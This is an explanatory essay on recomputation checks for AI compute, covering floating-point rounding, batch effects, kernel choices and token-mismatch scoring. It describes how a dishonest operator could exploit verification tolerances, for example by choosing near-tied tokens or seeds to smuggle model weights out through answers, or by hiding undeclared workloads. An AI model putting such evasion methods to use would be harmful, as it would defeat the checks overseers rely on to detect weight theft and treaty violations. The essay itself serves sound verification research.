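# Can the tolerance for rounding differences hide covert signals or computation from verification by recomputation?

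## How recomputation checks work, and why honest re-runs can disagree

Verification by recomputation is a method for checking what an AI data centre has computed. The party that operates the hardware, the prover, declares its work and keeps records of it. An outside party, the verifier, picks some of the records, runs the same computations again from the recorded inputs and compares the results. Computers round numbers, and AI chips can add up the same long sum in different orders, so an honest re-run often differs from the original in its last bits. Because a small difference doesn't prove that a declaration was false, verifiers tend to accept deviations up to some tolerance. A dishonest prover might use this tolerance to smuggle out information or hide undeclared work.

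### Who checks whom

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, describes the usual arrangement. The prover claims that a program f, run on input x, gave output y, or f(x) = y. The verifier chooses which claims to test after they are made. Cankaya assumes the prover is a covert adversary, Aumann and Lindell's term in cryptography for someone who cheats only where detection is unlikely.

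This assumption reduces the work the verifier has to do. Cankaya's *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (2026), a working draft of an inspection system for rival states, explains that cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of detection times the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain. A covert attacker loses everything at the first failure, whereas an openly malicious one can try again. But cheating, a flipped memory bit and a bug in the checking software can all produce similar mismatches, and a prover who can blame a malfunction has less to fear. Rounding is an unusually good excuse because honest provers produce the same differences.

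Recomputation comes up in two settings. One is an agreement between states to limit AI development. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, start from the worry that states won't restrain themselves if they can't trust others to do the same, because they could fall behind. The prover here may be a government together with its companies, and the verifier a rival government that must not see the prover's secrets. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a scheme in which a data centre keeps a registry of what its chips did and the verifier re-runs part of the declared work in a facility that both sides trust. The prover then argues that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. They call such a trusted facility "a tall order".

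The other setting is the theft of a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up. Anyone who has the weights has the model. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) suppose that an attacker has taken over an inference server, the machine that runs the model to answer users, and wants to pass the weights to an accomplice by hiding them in ordinary-looking answers. The compromised server is the prover, and an isolated server at the same company is the verifier. They estimate that, without checks, a one-terabyte model could be smuggled out in about a day through a service that sends a terabyte of traffic daily. This verifier's job is easier than a treaty inspector's because it already has the true weights, the code and the logs. Rinberg and colleagues also assume that the attacker can't use side channels such as the timing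 of messages, so the weights can leave only through the text.

### One check, from log to verdict

Before any re-run, a logging system outside the prover's control stores the input and output of every request, the exact model and code version, and the sampling seed, a number that fixes the random draws used to pick the answer's words. Rinberg and colleagues require a log that nobody can edit undetected. Otherwise the attacker could log the answer the model would have given and send out a different one.

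A treaty inspector can't read such a log directly, so the designs for that setting use hashes, which are short fingerprints of data that change if a single bit of the data changes. Devices on the data centre's network cables hash the passing traffic and give the verifier only the hashes, while the prover keeps the readable data. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), the prover records which prompts and outputs belong to which hash. When the verifier challenges a hash, the prover must supply everything needed to rebuild the same stream of network frames and hash it again. The two hashes must match exactly, so any tolerance has to enter later, when the verifier compares a recomputed result with a record that the hash has already fixed.

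The verifier then picks records at random. The prover must be unable to predict or influence the choice, or it could confine its cheating to records that nobody will check. Shavit's (2023) *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, an early proposal for monitoring training runs, similarly requires chips to save snapshots of the weights at random times, because a prover who knew the schedule could swap in false weights just before each snapshot.

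The verifier then re-runs the drawn records with its own trusted copy of the model. For cases where the verifier can't trust the fast chips it needs for this, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes sending them the inputs but not the claimed output, so that a compromised chip can't fake a match without doing the computation. A small, simple device that the verifier does trust compares the results. If they disagree, the prover gave false information about the set-up, something broke, or the work was not what the prover said it was, and investigators have to find out which.

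Checking an answer is faster than writing it. A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token it writes depends on all the tokens before it, so it must write them one at a time. This phase, called decode, uses the chip inefficiently because the chip has to fetch stored intermediate results from memory again for every token. Reading a prompt is much faster because all its tokens already exist. The model can process them in parallel, in a single pass called prefill, which produces a prediction of the next token at every position.

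The verifier therefore treats the prompt and the finished answer together as one long prompt. For each position in the answer, a single prefill pass gives the model's scores for every candidate next token, given the text that actually came before. The verifier applies the recorded random draw to those scores to select a token, called the prescribed token. A position where the served token differs from the prescribed one is a token mismatch. In *DiFR*, a method for checking commercial AI providers, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) put prefill at three to five times the speed of decode. Rinberg and colleagues put it at three to ten times.

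Prefill also prevents one mismatch from causing others. If the verifier wrote its own answer from scratch, the two texts would diverge at the first differing token, and everything after it would be useless for comparison. With prefill, the verifier always continues from the served text, so each mismatch is counted separately. However, prefill uses matrices of a different shape than decode does, which can itself change the last bits.

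### How many records to draw

Suppose that a share p of the records is false and that the verifier draws k of them independently. Each draw misses the false records with probability 1 − p, so all k draws miss with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of drawing at least one false record is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If one record in a thousand is false (p = 0.001) and the verifier draws 3,200, then (0.999)^3,200 is about 0.04, and P is about 96%. The formula doesn't include the total number of records, so a sample of 3,200 works as well for a billion records as for a million. This is why recomputation looks practical for very large data centres. Rarer cheating takes more checks to find. According to the table in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, 300 checks catch a 1% rate of false records with 95% probability, but 1,000 checks catch a 0.1% rate with only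 63% probability.

The calculation assumes that the verifier recognises every false record it draws. Cankaya's draft states this as a condition of its table, but it's easy to miss when someone quotes only the percentages. If the verifier recognises a drawn false record only with probability d, then p in the formula shrinks to d × p. With d = 0.1, the 3,200 draws that gave 96% give about 27%. If the cheat fits entirely inside the tolerance, d = 0 and no sample is large enough to detect it.

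In a related calculation, Rinberg and colleagues find that if 1% of messages carry hidden data and one is enough to expose the attacker, a verifier needs 460 samples for 99% confidence of drawing one. If the verifier needs 100 such messages to tell an attack from noise, the figure rises to 12,460. Checking that many still takes little compute, but the calculation assumes that evidence accumulates across messages.

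A verifier can't treat every difference as proof of cheating. If only one in a thousand honest records failed the comparison, a sample of 3,200 from an honest prover would still produce about three false alarms. Honest records fail far more often than that when the verifier requires an exact match.

### Why an honest re-run differs

Baker and colleagues list six obstacles to replaying a model's answers exactly. Some, unlike rounding, are easy to address. Random draws can be repeated if the prover records the seeds. Hardware faults are very rare. Two studies they cite found memory errors at rates on the order of up to one and up to thirty per billion hours of a device's operation.

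Computers store most non-whole numbers in floating-point form, which is scientific notation in binary with a fixed number of digits. (Goldberg's *What Every Computer Scientist Should Know About Floating-Point Arithmetic* (1991) is the classic tutorial.) The common 32-bit format, FP32, keeps 24 significant binary digits. The gap between one representable number and the next is called a unit in the last place, or ULP, and it grows with the size of the numbers. Between 1 and 2 it is 2^−23, roughly a ten-millionth. From 2^24 (16,777,216) up to 2^25 it is 2, so FP32 cannot represent 16,777,217. When a result falls between two representable numbers, the chip has to round it to one of them.

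Because each addition rounds, the grouping of the terms can change the sum. Mathematicians call this nonassociativity, and three numbers are enough to show it:

(2^24 + 1) + 1 = 2^24

2^24 + (1 + 1) = 2^24 + 2

In the upper line, 2^24 + 1 lies exactly halfway between two representable numbers. The standard rule for ties picks the neighbour whose last binary digit is zero, which is 2^24, so the first 1 is lost, and the second is lost the same way. In the lower line, the two ones are added first to make 2, and 2^24 + 2 can be represented exactly. Both answers follow the rules of the format, and they differ by one ULP.

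Language models do a huge amount of this sort of addition, because most of their work is matrix multiplication, where each entry of the result is a sum of often thousands of products. A GPU, the kind of chip that runs most such models, splits a sum into pieces, adds up the pieces in parallel and then combines the results. The order of these additions, called the reduction order, depends on the chip and the software, and often on how many other requests the chip is handling in the same batch. AI chips also use coarser number formats to save time and memory. BF16, a popular one, has only 8 significant binary digits, so 256 + 1 comes out as 256. The differences are tiny at first, but they can grow because each layer of the model computes with the slightly different numbers from the layer before.

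Rounding differences can grow large enough to change the text a model produces. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers sent the same input to Qwen3-235B 1,000 times and got 80 different outputs, even though the model was set to always choose its highest-scoring token, which involves no random draws.

### From a last bit to a different text

To see how a difference far behind the decimal point can turn into a different word, it helps to know how the model picks a token. For each candidate token i it computes a score, the logit ℓ_i. Chatbots don't usually take the highest logit every time. They draw at random in a way that favours high logits, and a setting called the temperature, T, controls how much chance enters. A common way to make the draw is the Gumbel-max method. For each candidate, the software draws a random number g_i from a particular bell-like but lopsided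 distribution, the Gumbel distribution, and then picks the token with the largest value of

z_i = ℓ_i + T × g_i.

Because the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, each token is chosen with exactly its probability under the model, which is proportional to e^(ℓ_i/T).

Software generates the random-looking g_i from the sampling seed, and the same seed gives the same g_i, so a verifier who knows the seed can repeat the draw. As Karvonen and colleagues point out, any disagreement about the token must then come from numerical differences in the logits. Without the seed, a verifier could judge only whether an answer was plausible for the model, and a model can give a vast number of plausible answers to most questions.

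Suppose that the text so far is "the cat sat", that T is 1, and that two candidates are nearly tied (the numbers are invented):

| Candidate | Random number | Prover's logit | Prover's total | Verifier's logit | Verifier's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | 0.4100 | 5.1203 | **5.5303** | 5.1203 | 5.5303 |
| beside | 1.2201 | 4.3101 | 5.5302 | 4.3103 | **5.5304** |

The verifier's logit for "beside" came out higher by 0.0002, which is enough to make "beside" the top token instead of "on". One run then continues from "the cat sat on" and the other from "the cat sat beside", and they will usually produce different text from there. A rounding difference in one sum can therefore change the rest of the answer.

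Near-ties like this are uncommon. Karvonen and colleagues found that over 98% of tokens matched exactly between provider and verifier, and that where they differed there were typically only two or three candidate tokens. So the seed removes nearly all of the freedom in the choice of words, but the verifier still can't demand perfect agreement and has to decide which mismatches to accept. If 2% of tokens mismatched, independently of one another, an honest answer of 500 tokens would contain about ten mismatches, and only one such answer in about 24,000 would match throughout.

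All this holds only if the prover didn't choose the seed. An attacker who can pick seeds, or restart a request until a useful seed comes up, can steer the model towards answers that carry a message, and every token will still match on replay, even with exact arithmetic. Rinberg and colleagues therefore require a trusted source of randomness that ties each seed to its request.

### A hidden signal and a hidden workload

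Covert signals and covert computation are different things that might hide in the tolerance, but discussions of verification often mention them together. Cankaya, for instance, lists both among the ways to exploit unverifiable rounding.

A covert signal is information hidden in outputs that look normal, and hiding information this way is called steganography. When "on" and "beside" are so close that the verifier would accept either, a dishonest server can choose between them, and an accomplice who can work out that there was a choice learns one bit. The natural measure of a signal is the number of bits that get out, and the sender needs some freedom in the output to send them. Covert signals are the danger in the weight-theft setting, where the attacker may run exactly the declared model and requests and tamper only with the choice of tokens.

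Covert computation is work that the prover does on monitored hardware without declaring it, such as training a forbidden model. It is measured in chip time and need not affect the declared outputs. A prover could answer every declared request correctly, bit for bit, and train another model in the remaining hours, and comparing outputs would not reveal it. Baker and colleagues therefore separate the task of checking that declared work is what the prover claims from the task of checking that no large undeclared work exists. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* similarly argues that enough successful replays rule out hidden workloads, because the cluster would have had no time or free capacity left for them. A matching output contributes to that argument only by confirming one item in the record of how the cluster's time was used.

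Rounding still affects covert computation, though less directly. Cankaya's concern is that a prover might add unreported requests to a batch, or might run faster software than it declared and use the time saved. Either change can alter the order of additions, and so the last bits of the declared results. A verifier who ignores those bits loses that evidence. The tolerance can therefore carry a covert signal, but it hides at most one kind of evidence of a covert workload, and the limits on chip time and memory still apply.

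The two can also depend on each other. If every link out of the building is monitored, the results of a hidden workload can leave only as a covert signal. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* therefore suggests that an upper limit on covert bandwidth could make undisclosed use of the prover's chips infeasible, even if some hidden bits still get through.

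## Which numerical differences are random and which are choices

How much a verifier has to tolerate depends on what causes the differences in the last bits. Engineers tend to call all of these differences "nondeterminism", but some are random and others result from choices, and the two kinds have nearly opposite consequences for a prover.

Let F(x, c) be the result of running a model on an input x under conditions c. The input includes the weights and the sampling seed, and the conditions include the type of chip, the software versions, the number of chips and the batch size. A computation is nondeterministic if F(x, c) can have different bits in two runs with the same x and c. It is non-invariant if the same x and c always give the same bits, but changing c can change them. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego et al., 2026), which describes a way to make selected requests reproducible, draws the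 same distinction between "repeat variation" and "execution-configuration variation".

When a difference is random, the verifier has to accept any of the possible results, because no record would let it predict which one to expect. A non-invariant computation has exactly one right result for each set of conditions. If the prover blames a mismatch on a different batch size, the verifier can ask what the batch size was, re-run the computation with it and compare again. If the bits now match, the match is also some evidence of how the prover ran its hardware. But the prover must declare its conditions before it knows which records the verifier will check. Otherwise, it could try out settings until one happened to reproduce a false record.

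Whether a numerical difference counts as random depends partly on what the observer can see. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) points out that someone who sends a question to a public chatbot can't see how many other requests share the chip, so the traffic looks random to them. The operator can read that number from a log. But no one can practically log some other influences, such as the exact moment each part of a chip finishes its work. In practice, then, a result is random when no feasible record would determine it.

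### Arithmetic fixed in silicon

Most of the arithmetic in a language model takes place in tensor cores, the units of an NVIDIA GPU that multiply small blocks of matrices. NVIDIA documents little about how they round. In *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, Khattak and Mikaitis (2025) inferred the rounding behavior from the cores' outputs. They fed in numbers chosen to expose single-bit differences, built a software model of the circuit, and corrected the model until it agreed with real chips on millions of random inputs.

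A tensor core adds several products at once. It shifts them to line up with the largest, drops the lowest bits that no longer fit, and adds what is left. For 16-bit inputs, the V100 of 2017 adds four products at a time, the A100 eight, and the H100 and B200 sixteen. A sum of sixteen products is therefore truncated in four rounds on a V100 but only one on an H100. The two chips can give different results, but a given chip always does the sum the same way.

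Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, tested the order in which the hardware adds products. They filled one group of products with large numbers that cancel to zero and all the other places with tiny numbers. If the total was the same as when the group was all zeros, the hardware must have summed the group before adding the rest. Repeating this for every possible group showed how the small sums nest inside larger ones. They then used a CPU to reproduce, bit for bit, multiplications of 4,096 × 4,096 matrices on three generations of NVIDIA GPU. *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (2026) extends this kind of modelling to AMD hardware.

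Exponentials, reciprocals and square roots go through other dedicated circuits, which approximate the answer using built-in tables. Cankaya measured deviations of up to two ULP from the correctly rounded result, but they were the same every time. Software also introduces approximations. Many language models encode a token's position with sines and cosines, which different maths libraries round slightly differently. Compilers can also substitute faster, less exact versions of these functions. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a model family from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a set-up that leaves these substitutions off unless a programmer asks for them.

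### How software sets the order of a sum

Above the level of the tensor core, software determines which numbers are added together. A kernel is a program that performs one operation on a GPU, such as a matrix multiplication. NVIDIA's cuBLAS library contains many matrix multiplication kernels and selects one by fixed rules that depend on the matrix shapes, the number format and the library version.

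A typical kernel cuts the result matrix into rectangular tiles and assigns each tile to one of the GPU's processors. With tiles of 128 × 128, a result of 1,024 × 1,024 makes 64 tiles. An H100 has 132 processors, so more than half would be idle. To use them, a kernel can apply split-K, which divides each long sum among several processors and so changes how the terms are grouped. In FP32, adding 2^24, 1, 1 and 1 from left to right always gives 2^24, while adding the first two and the last two separately and then combining the sums always gives 2^24 + 2.

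Batch size matters because the software stacks the tokens of all the requests in a batch into one matrix, so more requests mean more rows and possibly a different kernel. In a demonstration by Thinking Machines Lab, multiplying the same two matrices a thousand times on a GPU gave identical bits every time. In exact arithmetic, multiplying only the first row of a large matrix by another matrix would also give the same result as the first row of the full product. But in the demonstration the two differed by as much as 1,669, in sums whose terms ran up to a million.

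In attention, the part of a model that combines information from earlier tokens, the sums get longer as the text does. *Detent* (Xin, Feng et al., 2026) traced how FlashAttention-3, a fast attention kernel, sets both its number of splits and its tile width based on the batch. It also found that the boundary between prefill and decode affects how the terms are grouped. If the chip reads 100 tokens in prefill and then writes 50 in decode, it groups the terms differently than if it reads all 150 in prefill. A verifier who uses prefill to check decode therefore changes, by design, one of the conditions that affect the grouping.

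It is hard to tell from the code which changes affect the results, so Xin and colleagues had to measure them. On one model, two tile widths gave different values for 31 of 32 log-probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to tokens). On another, 18 settings for one kernel gave bit-for-bit identical results. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026), a study of GPU kernels, also reports that the results of released kernels can depend on the batch through several mechanisms, including how work is divided and which algorithm is chosen.

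A model too large for one GPU must be split among several, and how to split it is another choice. Tensor parallelism divides each matrix among the GPUs, which compute partial sums and then combine them. The number of GPUs and the method of combining both affect the order of addition, and the software may choose the method based on how much data it has to send. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number of GPUs, the batch size or the GPU version can significantly change a model's responses. Pipeline parallelism instead gives each GPU a run of whole layers, so the GPUs only pass finished numbers to one another. Cankaya found identical results when running a model this way on one, two and four A100s.

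### What changes when nothing changes

Cankaya tested how much of this variation remains once the conditions are fixed. The experiments used two common programs for running language models, vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, on GPUs rented from two cloud companies. Both programs were unmodified, and the settings that force reproducible results were left off. Cankaya typically used prompts of about 10,000 tokens and compared log-probabilities and, where the software gave access to them, the model's internal values. When comparing decode runs under different conditions, Cankaya fed the same tokens into each to keep the texts from diverging.

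The measure was the L2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences, which is zero only if every number matches. Repeated runs with the same GPU model, software, number format, kernels and degree of tensor parallelism had a distance of zero, apart from one kernel discussed below. Two physical A100s from different cloud companies also produced identical numbers, so small manufacturing differences between chips do not explain a mismatch.

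Changing the GPU model was another matter. Cankaya ran Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, ten times on each of seven types of GPU, with a prompt of 1,134 tokens and a batch size of one. All ten runs on each type were identical. The two versions of the A100 also matched each other, as did two versions of the H100 and the closely related H200. Between these groups, the distances in the hidden states (the numbers that pass from one layer to the next) were as follows:

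| | A100 | A40 | H100 and H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A40 | 0.496 | | |
| H100 and H200 | 0.526 | 0.549 | |
| L40S | 0.450 | 0.576 | 0.456 |

These distances are all nonzero, which matters more than their sizes, since the sizes mean little without a scale. Cankaya reads the nonzero distances as boundaries between chip architectures. But differences in the tensor cores can't fully explain them. Khattak and Mikaitis found that the L40S's tensor cores treat the 16-bit format used in this test exactly as the A100's do, yet the two chips are 0.450 apart. The A40 and the A100 also differ, even though they belong to the same generation. Something above the tensor cores must also differ, most likely the choice of kernels or the approximated functions.

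Some numerical differences between GPUs depend on software. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) presents a kernel design that gave identical results for a model's linear layers (its plain matrix multiplications) on three generations of NVIDIA GPU. So a prover that uses mixed hardware doesn't necessarily need a tolerance for hardware differences.

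Changing software versions sometimes changes the results too. On A100s, Cankaya got identical bits from versions 12.8 and 12.9 of CUDA, NVIDIA's basic software for GPU computing. Between versions 11.8 and 12.1, the hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B diverged by 1–5% of their magnitude, with the error accumulating from layer to layer. Cankaya attributes this to changes in the cuBLAS kernels. NVIDIA warned about such differences in an old passage of the cuBLAS documentation, quoted in the forum thread *cublasSgemm produces non-trivially different results in CUDA 9.1 vs CUDA 8.0*. There, NVIDIA guarantees the same bits on every run for GPUs with the same architecture and number of processors, but not across versions.

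A difference of several per cent is much bigger than the phrase "last bits" suggests. A verifier who didn't know which software version was used would need a wide tolerance to accept the difference. Knowing the version would remove the need for any tolerance, because the verifier could install it.

### Batch sizes that give the same bits

Changing the batch size doesn't always change the numerical results. Cankaya found "equivalence classes" of batch sizes that gave bit-identical results for the first request in the batch. In decode, for instance, batches of four and five sometimes gave identical results. The classes were the same for every prompt of a given length.

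The pattern follows from the shapes of the matrices. In prefill, the number of rows is the batch size times the length of the prompts, so four prompts of 1,000 tokens make 4,000 rows. In decode, each request contributes only its newest token, so the same four requests make four rows. Kernels for such small matrices are optimised for certain row counts, so neighbouring batch sizes can have the same order of addition.

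In prefill, longer texts made the matrices so large that the library used the same kernels whatever the batch size, and above about 4,000 tokens Cankaya saw no effect of batch size. In decode, by contrast, longer texts made the equivalence classes rarer, probably because the sums in attention got longer and the software divided them in more ways. Cankaya observed the 4,000-token threshold on particular models, GPUs and software, so a verifier can't count on it elsewhere.

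Batch sizes in the same equivalence class produce the same bits, so a verifier can replay a request without knowing the exact batch size. However, the verifier also can't use the bits to check the prover's declared batch size against others within that class.

Cankaya also found that the text of the neighbouring requests did not change the first request's results in any experiment. This would be expected if the kernel's order of addition depends on the shape of the data and not on its values.

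However, the shape also depends on the lengths of the neighbouring requests in the batch. Qi and colleagues ran the same request ten times with different neighbours and a fixed batch size, for each of about 1,300 combinations of model, GPU, request and batch size. Ordinary batching pads every request to the length of the longest, and with it only 53% of pairs of runs produced the same 500-token answer. When they also fixed the padded length, all pairs produced the same answer, even though the neighbours still differed in text and length.

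These results are consistent with Cankaya's, but they show that recording the batch size is not always enough, as Cankaya acknowledges in a footnote. If a system mixes prefill and decode in one pass, the prover must also record each request's phase and length, which is still a small amount of data.

### Additions in a random order

The one clear case of randomness in Cankaya's experiments came from atomic additions. Normally a kernel fixes the order in which it combines partial sums. With atomic additions, each processor adds its partial sum to a common total as soon as that sum is ready. The hardware guarantees that no partial sum is lost, but the order depends on when each processor finishes, which varies with memory delays, cache state, clock speed and even chip temperature.

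Cankaya traced the problem to kernels for quantized models, which store their weights in fewer bits to save memory. Repeated runs of Qwen3-8B gave identical results in one quantized format. They also matched in a second format, GPTQ, when vLLM used its default kernel, Marlin. When Cankaya switched Marlin off, vLLM fell back on an older kernel that uses atomic additions, and repeated runs diverged. The weights and format were the same in both cases, so one software setting determined whether the results were repeatable.

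The randomness is therefore a kind of choice, because the prover can't control the order of the additions but can decide whether to use a kernel that leaves the order open. NVIDIA's guide *Controlling Floating-Point Determinism in NVIDIA CCCL* describes three levels of determinism for adding up a list of numbers. The first allows atomic additions, so its results may vary from run to run. The default uses a fixed order and always gives the same result on the same GPU. The strictest gives the same result on different GPUs, but takes 20–30% longer for large inputs. A treaty could ban the first level for monitored work.

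Cankaya concludes that inference with vLLM and Transformers on NVIDIA GPUs is deterministic unless the software uses atomics. Later results suggest this is slightly too broad. Qi and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on an H100 with a single request in the batch, always choosing the highest-scoring token. With the default settings, which selected an attention kernel from NVIDIA's cuDNN library, four repeats of one set-up gave two different texts, and three repeats of another gave three. In one case, a logit at the 280th token changed from 24.625 to 24.5, the neighbouring number in BF16. This difference of one ULP reversed the order of two candidates and changed the rest of the answer.

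When Qi and colleagues turned off that kernel and a reduced-precision number format, all the repeats agreed. They identified the kernel on the diverging path but not what inside it caused the variation, so the cause may or may not have been an atomic addition. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), a study of cryptographic proofs for inference, also reports unexplained variation. Four of 20 repeated runs on the same input produced different tokens from the run they were compared with.

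The parties should test each software set-up for repeatability before relying on it for verification, because a prover who uses an untested kernel might have an honest excuse for a mismatch. Once the parties have agreed on kernels that give repeatable results, the prover no longer has that excuse.

### Eighty answers to one question

This may seem to conflict with the experiment mentioned earlier, in which the same prompt produced 80 different answers. Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and generated 1,000 tokens for each answer. The most common answer appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

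The Lab then repeated the experiment with batch-invariant kernels, which are somewhat slower but add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. All 1,000 answers were identical.

Cankaya held the batch size constant and saw no differences, whereas Thinking Machines Lab let it vary with the server's load and got 80 different answers. These findings are consistent if changes in batch size caused the differences. A long answer takes a thousand passes through the model, and the batch size can change between passes, so even if each sum has only a few possible results, there are many possible sequences of results over the whole answer.

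The Lab's second run doesn't prove this by itself, because the new kernels replaced the old ones entirely and would also have removed any atomic additions the old ones contained. But according to the article, a typical forward pass (one run of the data through the model's layers) contains no atomic additions, and Cankaya's repeats on unmodified software support that. Xin and colleagues provide a further check with SGLang, another program for serving models, where changing only the load altered the model's answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems.

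Users of such a server can reasonably call it unpredictable, but if the prover kept a log of the batches, a verifier could reproduce each of the 80 answers.

### When neighbours change the computation itself

Mixture-of-experts models, which include Qwen3-235B and many of the largest current models, are a harder test for these definitions. Each of their expert layers contains many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. In the usual design, the router picks the experts with the highest scores for that token, regardless of neighbouring tokens' scores.

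The conclusions so far seem to hold for mixture-of-experts models. Cankaya ran several of them on texts of about 120,000 tokens, and all but one gave identical log-probabilities on repeated runs. The exception, Kimi-K2-Thinking, varied because of its quantization kernel. Cankaya also read the router code for one model in the Transformers library and found that it adds up the experts' outputs in a fixed order. Routing can still amplify rounding differences, since a tiny change in a score may send a token to a different expert when two are almost tied.

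In other designs, the experts choose the tokens. *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts* (2023) describes a scheme in which every expert has a limited number of places and takes the highest-scoring tokens from the whole group. Several experts may pick the same token, and some tokens are not picked at all. Suppose an expert has two places and our token scores 0.6. If its two neighbours score 0.7 and 0.5, the expert takes our token. If a token scoring 0.8 replaces the one scoring 0.5, the expert leaves ours out, even though the batch size and the lengths are the same.

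*Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (2024) therefore treats such a model as a function of the entire batch. The difference would appear even in exact arithmetic, so rounding doesn't cause it and batch-invariant kernels wouldn't remove it. Qi and colleagues warn of a similar effect in systems where a full expert drops excess tokens.

This is non-invariance as defined above. The same batch gives the same result each time, but the result for one request now depends on the text of the other requests. Cankaya's finding that the neighbours' text never mattered therefore holds for the models tested but can't be a general rule. To replay one request from a model with this kind of routing, the verifier needs the whole batch, including other users' text. Cankaya mentions recording whole batches as an alternative to recording their size, and here it would be the only option.

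### Who controls each source

Most of the conditions stay the same while a prover keeps the same hardware and software, so it has to declare them only once. The batch changes all the time, but Cankaya's basic scheme adds only one whole number per pass to the log.

| Source of the difference | Random or chosen? | Who controls it? | Can the prover record it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of addition inside tensor cores | Chosen with the GPU | Chip maker, and the prover when it picks the GPU | Yes, as the GPU model |
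| Approximate exponentials, square roots and similar functions | Chosen | Chip maker and software authors | Yes, as the GPU model and software versions |
| Kernel, tile size and split-K | Chosen by fixed rules | Library authors, and the prover when it picks the library | Yes, through the versions and matrix shapes |
| Library version | Chosen | Prover | Yes |
| Tensor parallelism | Chosen | Prover | Yes |
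| Batch size | Repeatable, but varies with traffic | Prover's scheduling software and its users | Yes, one number per pass |
| Lengths of neighbouring requests, and the mix of prefill and decode | Repeatable, but varies with traffic | Prover's scheduling software and its users | Yes, a few numbers per request |
| Experts with limited places | Repeatable, but depends on the neighbours' text | Model designer and users | Only by keeping the whole batch |
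| Atomic additions | Random order, but chosen kernel | Hardware timing sets the order; the prover picks the kernel | The kernel, but not the order |
| cuDNN attention on the H100, as tested by Qi and colleagues | Varies on repeats, cause unknown | Prover can switch it off | The setting, but not its effect |

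## What a tolerance accepts, and how far results can be steered within it

A prover can record most of the conditions that affect rounding, and a verifier who reproduced them all could demand identical bits. Most published checks are instead meant for verifiers who lack the prover's exact hardware or software, so they accept results that are close enough, and each check defines "close" in its own way.

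A tolerance is therefore a set of accepted results. Let r be the result that the verifier recomputes, and let D(y, r) measure how far a declared result y is from it. The verifier accepts every y in the set

A = {y : D(y, r) ≤ τ},

where τ is a threshold. If the verifier accepts only r itself, the check is bit-exact. Otherwise an honest prover returns whichever member of A its hardware happens to produce, and a dishonest prover can pick the member it likes best.

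Hashes don't remove this freedom. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, describe an audit in which a cloud provider commits to hashes of a model's intermediate results. The auditor then recomputes part of the model and checks that the results match the stored ones within a floating-point tolerance. The hashes stop the provider from changing its numbers later, but it could have chosen any numbers within the tolerance before committing to them. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) treats any change inside its error budget as rounding noise and doesn't count it as a detectable attack.

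How far results can be steered within a tolerance depends on what the verifier compares. Published schemes compare the served tokens, compressed copies of the model's internal numbers, or the output of each operation.

### Scoring a token mismatch

The crudest tolerance on tokens would be a quota of mismatches. It would treat "on" in place of "beside", a near-tie in the earlier example, the same as a word that makes no sense. Karvonen and colleagues developed a finer measure called Token-DiFR, short for "token divergence from reference". The verifier uses its own logits and the recorded seed to compute the total z_i = ℓ_i + T × g_i for every candidate token. The score of the served token is

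δ = z_prescribed − z_served.

The prescribed token has the largest total by definition, so δ is never negative, and it is zero when the served token matches the prescribed one. In the example, the verifier's totals were 5.5304 for "beside" and 5.5303 for "on", so δ is 0.0001 if "on" is served.

Honest mismatches get low scores because rounding changes the totals only slightly. Suppose that rounding shifts every logit by at most ε. An honest prover serves the token with the largest total in its own run. Switching to the verifier's logits can lower this token's total by at most ε and raise the prescribed token's total by at most ε, so δ can't exceed 2ε. This limit doesn't apply to a token that the prover chose for some other reason.

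Most services discard unlikely candidates before drawing a token. If an honest token is near the cut-off, rounding can remove it from the verifier's list, which makes its score infinite. In the experiments, this happened to about one honest token in 2,000 on two small models, and to one in 400 in the noisiest honest set-up. A verifier who rejected every such token would constantly raise false alarms. Karvonen and colleagues therefore cap each score, average the scores over a batch of tokens, and compare the average with a threshold set from honest runs.

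When the verifier averages over a batch of tokens, the threshold limits the average and not each token, so a few tokens can be far from the prescribed ones as long as the rest match.

### How many tokens detection takes

Karvonen and colleagues tested the score on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. They generated answers of up to 512 tokens to 2,000 prompts, in honest and dishonest set-ups. The honest set-ups varied the GPU type, the number of GPUs and the serving program. One dishonest set-up used 4-bit quantization, which makes a model cheaper to run but slightly worse.

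They report the results as AUC, the probability that a random batch from the dishonest set-up scores higher than a random honest batch. An AUC of 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect separation. The last column below counts only thresholds that flag fewer than 1% of honest batches, rescaled so that 0.5 is again guesswork. The figures are for detecting 4-bit quantization of Qwen3-30B-A3B:

| Tokens in the batch | AUC | AUC with under 1% false alarms |
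|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.528 | 0.512 |
| 30 | 0.867 | 0.607 |
| 100 | 0.978 | 0.792 |
| 300 | 0.9993 | 0.977 |
| 1,000 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |

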